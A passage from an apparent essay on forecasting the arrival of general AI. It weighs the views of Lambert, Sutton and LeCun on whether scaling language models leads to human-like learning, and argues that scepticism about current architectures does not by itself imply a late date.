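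The essay's objection is based on AI's slow progress at operating ordinary computer programs. Software can often check whether a model succeeded at such a task, but it is still hard to have models practise the task many times. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem at once, each with identical files, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of human work, and many jobs are even harder to imitate than a website.

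Others expect present methods to make AI more useful without changing how it learns. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier but not to produce models "dramatically different in nature". Sutton said in the interview with Sequoia Capital that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

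Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in an interview that the French outlet Alliancy published in September 2026. If he is right, making them larger will never be enough, and forecasters cannot use METR's trend or a count of available FLOP to predict when human-like learning will arrive.

LeCun's view does not imply a late date, however. In 2025 he expected AGI in "several years", through a different architecture. His view is compatible with either 2030 or 2050, depending on when someone finds that architecture.

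He could also be right about language models while Patel is right about the date. A language model that never learns like a person might still run the experiments that lead to a system that does. A forecaster who doubts present architectures therefore needs a second reason to expect a late date, such as AI researchers running short of chips or failing to recognise the right idea when they test it.
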